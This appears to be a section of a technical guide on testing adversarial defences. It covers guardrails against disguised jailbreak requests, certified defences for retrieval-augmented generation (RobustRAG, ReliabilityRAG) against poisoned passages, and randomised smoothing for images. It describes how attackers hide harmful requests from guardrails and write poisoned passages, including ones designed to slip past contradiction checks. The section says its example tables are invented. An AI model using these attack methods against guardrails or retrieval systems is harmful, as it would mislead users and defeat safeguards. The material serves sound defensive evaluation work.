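The test program can also give a defence information it would not have in use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* with guardrails, which are separate classifiers that block harmful requests before they reach a language model. The model may also refuse a request that the guardrail lets through, but researchers usually credit the guardrail with all refusals.

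The researchers tested one guardrail with two models, using attacks that disguised each harmful request by rewriting it in another form. The guardrail always refuses with the same message, so they could count its refusals separately. The counts are per 100 requests.

| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request, which is in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
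| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can make a guardrail miss a request by putting it where the guardrail doesn't look. Only a tester can make the guardrail seem more effective by giving it the original request, because a deployed guardrail never receives that. The guardrail appeared to lower the attack success rate by 38–59 percentage points when it was given the original request, but lowered it by only 9–20 points when it read what the attacker had sent.

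The share of refusals does not measure the guardrail's benefit without a comparison with the undefended model, which might have refused many of the requests that the guardrail blocked. In such a comparison for another defence, the largest reduction in ASR shrank from 63 points to three once the defence read only what the attacker had sent. The three-point reduction could be due to chance.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues traced the problem to a reference program that stores only one version of each request, so it can't tell the original from the disguised one. They found similar risks in other test programs, but no other published result inflated by this fault. They also found that the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74–100% of harmless requests.

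Testers could make a similar mistake with retrieval. Some defences need an assumed number of poisoned passages, and setting it to the true number in every test gives the defence information that an operator would lack. It would be fairer to fix the assumed number in advance and vary the poison budget B. The scoring program should be given the attacker's target answer, but the defence should not, unless the defence runs only after a user has reported that answer.

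### Minimum results tables

All figures in these tables are invented. The first table covers an image defence that can reject inputs, tested on 1,000 images with a stated limit ε.

| Result | Unaltered images | Strongest single attack | Worst attack on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 88% | 46% | 41% |
| Rejected | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Wrong label | 8% | 46% | 53% (50–56%) |

The brackets give the 95% interval. The paper should include the same table for the classifier without the defence, and a plot of the last column against ε. If a defence can't reject inputs, its table has no middle row.

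The second table covers a retrieval defence tested on 100 questions with stated values of B and K. The poisoned columns use the worst attack on each question.

| Reply | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false answer | 2 | 1 | 70 | 18 (12–27) |
| Correct | 80 | 71 | 18 | 52 |
| Refuses | 5 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Another wrong answer | 10 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
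| Judge uncertain | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Below the table, the paper should give the number of target answers the defence prevented and introduced, here 55 and 3, and the judge's error rates for each defence. It should also list everything the defence could read and repeat the poisoned columns for every B tested. It should publish the full replies wherever that is safe, so that others can score them under a different rule.

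## Proven bounds as a complement to attack testing

A successful attack puts an upper bound on how well a defence protects, and a certificate proves a lower bound that holds against every attack within a stated limit. Suppose a proof covers 490 of 1,000 test images, and the best known attack makes the classifier mislabel 380 of the others. True robust accuracy is then between 49% and 62%, because a better attack might or might not succeed on the remaining 130 images. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow this range.

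### Randomised smoothing for images

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns an ordinary classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To label an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each and takes the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label from g cannot change under any alteration whose Euclidean length is less than

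R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker could change 100 pixel values by 16 steps each, on the 0–255 scale, without changing the label.

Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the proof works because the old and new clouds overlap. After a shift of length d, the most common label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, this minimum is 75% at d = 0.3 and half at d = 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds for a neural network of any size.

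Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a cautious lower bound on p_A, and set p_B to 1 − p_A. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound stays slightly below 100%, which limits R to about 3.8σ.

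The table gives their results on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, so accuracy on unaltered images falls. The figures come from 500 images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. They also date from 2019, so they do not show what the best certified classifiers achieve in 2026.

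These radii are small compared with the usual limit on pixel changes. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spread a change of length 0.5 evenly could move each one by only a third of a step. The certificate at that radius does not cover an attacker who may move every value by eight steps.

### A vote among retrieved passages

In an ordinary retrieval system, a single malicious passage can change the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence designed to prevent this. The model answers separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, so a malicious passage can change only the answer from its own group.

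The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose that of ten passages, eight support the correct answer, one supports a false answer and one abstains. Each time the attacker replaces a correct passage with one supporting the false answer, the correct answer loses a vote and the false answer gains one. The correct answer still wins 5 to 4 after three replacements, but loses 5 to 4 after four. Whatever the attacker writes, the correct answer wins as long as its original lead, here seven, is more than twice the number of replaced passages.

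An attacker who can only insert passages may do less damage, because inserted passages push out the lowest-ranked clean ones and the attacker can't choose which those are. Xiang and colleagues therefore remove the k′ lowest-ranked clean passages, where k′ is the number of malicious passages, and check whether the remaining lead is more than k′. If the four lowest-ranked passages in the example included the false one and the abstaining one, the correct answer would keep six votes, and four inserted passages could not outvote it.

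### What RobustRAG proves

Voting requires answers that match exactly, but a model may write "Mount Everest" once and "Everest is the highest" the next time. RobustRAG's keyword version instead counts words, each at most once per response, and the model writes the final answer using only the common ones.

To certify a question against one malicious passage among ten, the tester collects responses from the nine highest-ranked clean passages. Suppose a word needs three appearances to pass, "Everest" appears seven times, and "Nepal" and "Himalayas" appear twice each. The malicious passage can add one to any count, so "Everest" always passes, the attacker decides whether "Nepal" and "Himalayas" pass, and a word that only the attacker uses never passes. That leaves four possible sets of keywords. The tester runs the model on all four and certifies the question only if every answer is correct.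 If more than 15 words are borderline, there are too many sets to try, and the question counts as uncertified.

Another version, for longer answers, runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the resulting probabilities for each possible next word. Each passage can add at most 1 to a word's total, so a word with a large enough lead stays ahead whatever the attacker writes.

Both proofs hold even if the attacker knows the whole system, can write anything and can place the malicious passages at any rank. They assume that at most k′ of the retrieved passages are malicious. A certificate is also possible only if useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones.

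Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG has 71% accuracy on clean RealtimeQA passages and 38% certified accuracy, while ordinary RAG has 69% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy. Their experiments focus on one malicious passage among ten. Shen and colleagues later attacked RobustRAG in the same setting, on the same 100 questions, and it answered 53–70% correctly, depending on the attack and the model. The two papers used different models and prepared the passages differently, so their figures can't be combined to bound the accuracy of a single system. They do suggest a wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under the attacks tested.

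Tan, Zheng and colleagues, in *PRA-RAG*, have since proposed another way of combining answers with a robustness proof.

### What ReliabilityRAG proves

ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages whose separate answers don't contradict one another. Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction checks never err and fewer than half of the passages are malicious, this set is exactly the clean passages. The clean passages all agree, and any malicious passage would contradict them.

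Real contradiction checks make mistakes. A more general theorem assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and that the checks err independently and rarely enough. The chance of selecting a malicious passage then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. For small numbers, the theorem gives little assurance. Let m be the number of clean passages and μ a constant below one half. The proof requires the checks to find a false contradiction between two clean answers less than μ/m of the time, and part of its bound on the chance of failure is

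exp(−μ(m − 1)/6).

With one malicious passage among 20, this part alone is above 22%. Yet Shen and colleagues think an exact search for the largest set is practical only for up to about 20 passages.

They also simulated sets of ten and 20 passages, with contradictions falsely detected 5% of the time and missed 20% or 40% of the time. The chance of selecting a malicious passage stayed near zero until about three of the ten, or seven of the 20, were malicious. These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee them because the simulated error rates are higher than it allows. The simulation also assumed independent errors, whereas an attacker would look for wording that causes many errors at once.

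Neither of these theorems depends on rank, which the basic version uses only to choose between equally large sets. The sampling version for larger collections gives higher-ranked passages more weight, so rank affects its guarantee. If malicious passages have a total weight of η, a sample of two passages is clean with probability (1 − η)². With η = 0.1 that is 81%, and Shen and colleagues calculate that most of 20 samples will be clean at least 97.9% of the time. Under their weights for 50 passages, the top passage has a weight of about 0.1 and the lowest 28 together have slightly less, so the guarantee is about as strong with 28 malicious passages at the bottom as with one at the top.

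The 97.9% applies to the final selection only if the contradiction checks are perfect. In the experiment with the same settings, a malicious passage at rank 1 entered the selected set for 61% of questions. One likely reason is that the proof assumes every sample containing a malicious passage contradicts the clean ones. But the model may answer correctly from a mixed sample, which then joins the majority along with its malicious passage. Another likely reason is that many clean passages don't help with the question. The defence drops samples from which the model can't answer, so the malicious passage gains weight among those that remain.

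### Where the guarantees stop

A certificate covers only attackers who stay within its bound. The attack by Chen and colleagues could fill every place in the retrieved results, which exceeds the bounds for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, so its success against them doesn't contradict either proof.

The bound k′ also applies to the malicious passages retrieved, not to all those inserted into the collection. A certificate for k′ = 1 protects against a poison budget of B = 5 only if something else keeps four of the five passages out of the top K. PoisonedRAG often filled all five retrieval places with malicious passages, so the operator of a closed collection with an ordinary retriever should ask for a certificate with k′ at least as large as B.

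The proven property may also be narrower than what users care about. ReliabilityRAG's theorems concern which passages it selects, so the answer can still be wrong if the clean passages are wrong or unhelpful. RobustRAG's certificate covers the answer, but for long texts it covers only a quality score, so a biography could keep a high score and still contain a damaging false sentence.

Certified defences can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. The table shows Shen and colleagues' results, averaged over three models, with ten clean passages per question. The biographies have a quality score out of 100 instead of a percentage.

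| Task | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 68.3% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Natural Questions | 60.4% | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| Biographies | 75.5 | 58.6 | 75.5 |

RobustRAG loses the most on biographies, probably because a list of keywords leaves out much of what a long text needs. ReliabilityRAG gives the model whole passages and loses nothing on average, although its developers ran these tests themselves. But RobustRAG's certificate, unlike ReliabilityRAG's, does not depend on the accuracy of a contradiction checker.

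### Attacking a certified defence

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the defence, and the running system may differ from that description. If an attack succeeds within the bound on a certified case, either the code is faulty or an assumption is false. Randomised smoothing is a partial exception, because each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong. With a 0.1% error rate, at most about one in 1,000 attempts to certify an image should produce a wrong certificate.

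Seemingly harmless changes can invalidate a certificate. RobustRAG's proof relies on the model always giving the same answer to the same keywords, so an operator who turns on random sampling loses the guarantee. RobustRAG also sorts the keywords alphabetically. If they were sorted by frequency instead, the attacker could influence their order, which the proof does not cover. Replacing the model with a newer version requires new certificates, since the tester obtained the old ones by running the old model.

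A randomised smoothing certificate describes an ideal classifier that knows the exact probabilities, but the deployed classifier has to estimate them from noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. They acknowledge that an attacker can stay within the certified radius and still make the classifier abstain often, by bringing the leading label's share close to one half. A tester should therefore count abstentions under attack as well as wrong labels.

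ReliabilityRAG's proof assumes that a passage has the same effect whether the model reads it alone or with others. An attacker could write one that looks harmless alone and pushes the false answer only when other passages are present. Shen and colleagues mention this attack but consider it impractical, because a successful attack must produce an answer that differs from the clean ones. That reply is unconvincing, since the defence checks only the answers the model gives when it reads each passage alone. Their adaptive test, in which the malicious passage offered both answers, did not include this attack. RobustRAG's keyword version is less exposed, because the model is not given the passages when it writes the final answer.

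Good results under attack don't confirm that a defence works for the reason given in the proof. Shen and colleagues reversed each contradiction check with 50% probability, which made the results of the checks random. In a test using Mistral-7B and ten RealtimeQA passages, with the malicious passage ranked last, accuracy was still 51%, compared with 60% with normal checks and 12% without a defence. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from something other than detecting contradictions. Random contradictions probably left only a few passages in the selected set, often without the malicious one.

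Testers also need strong attacks to measure how much protection remains beyond the certified limit. Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed ImageNet classifier at distances beyond the certified radius, using 20 gradient steps and averaging over 1,000 noise draws at each step. They note that the attack's loss did not match the attacker's real aim, which is to make a wrong label more common than the correct one. If that attack fails, the classifier may therefore be more robust than its certificate guarantees, or the attack may just have been too weak.
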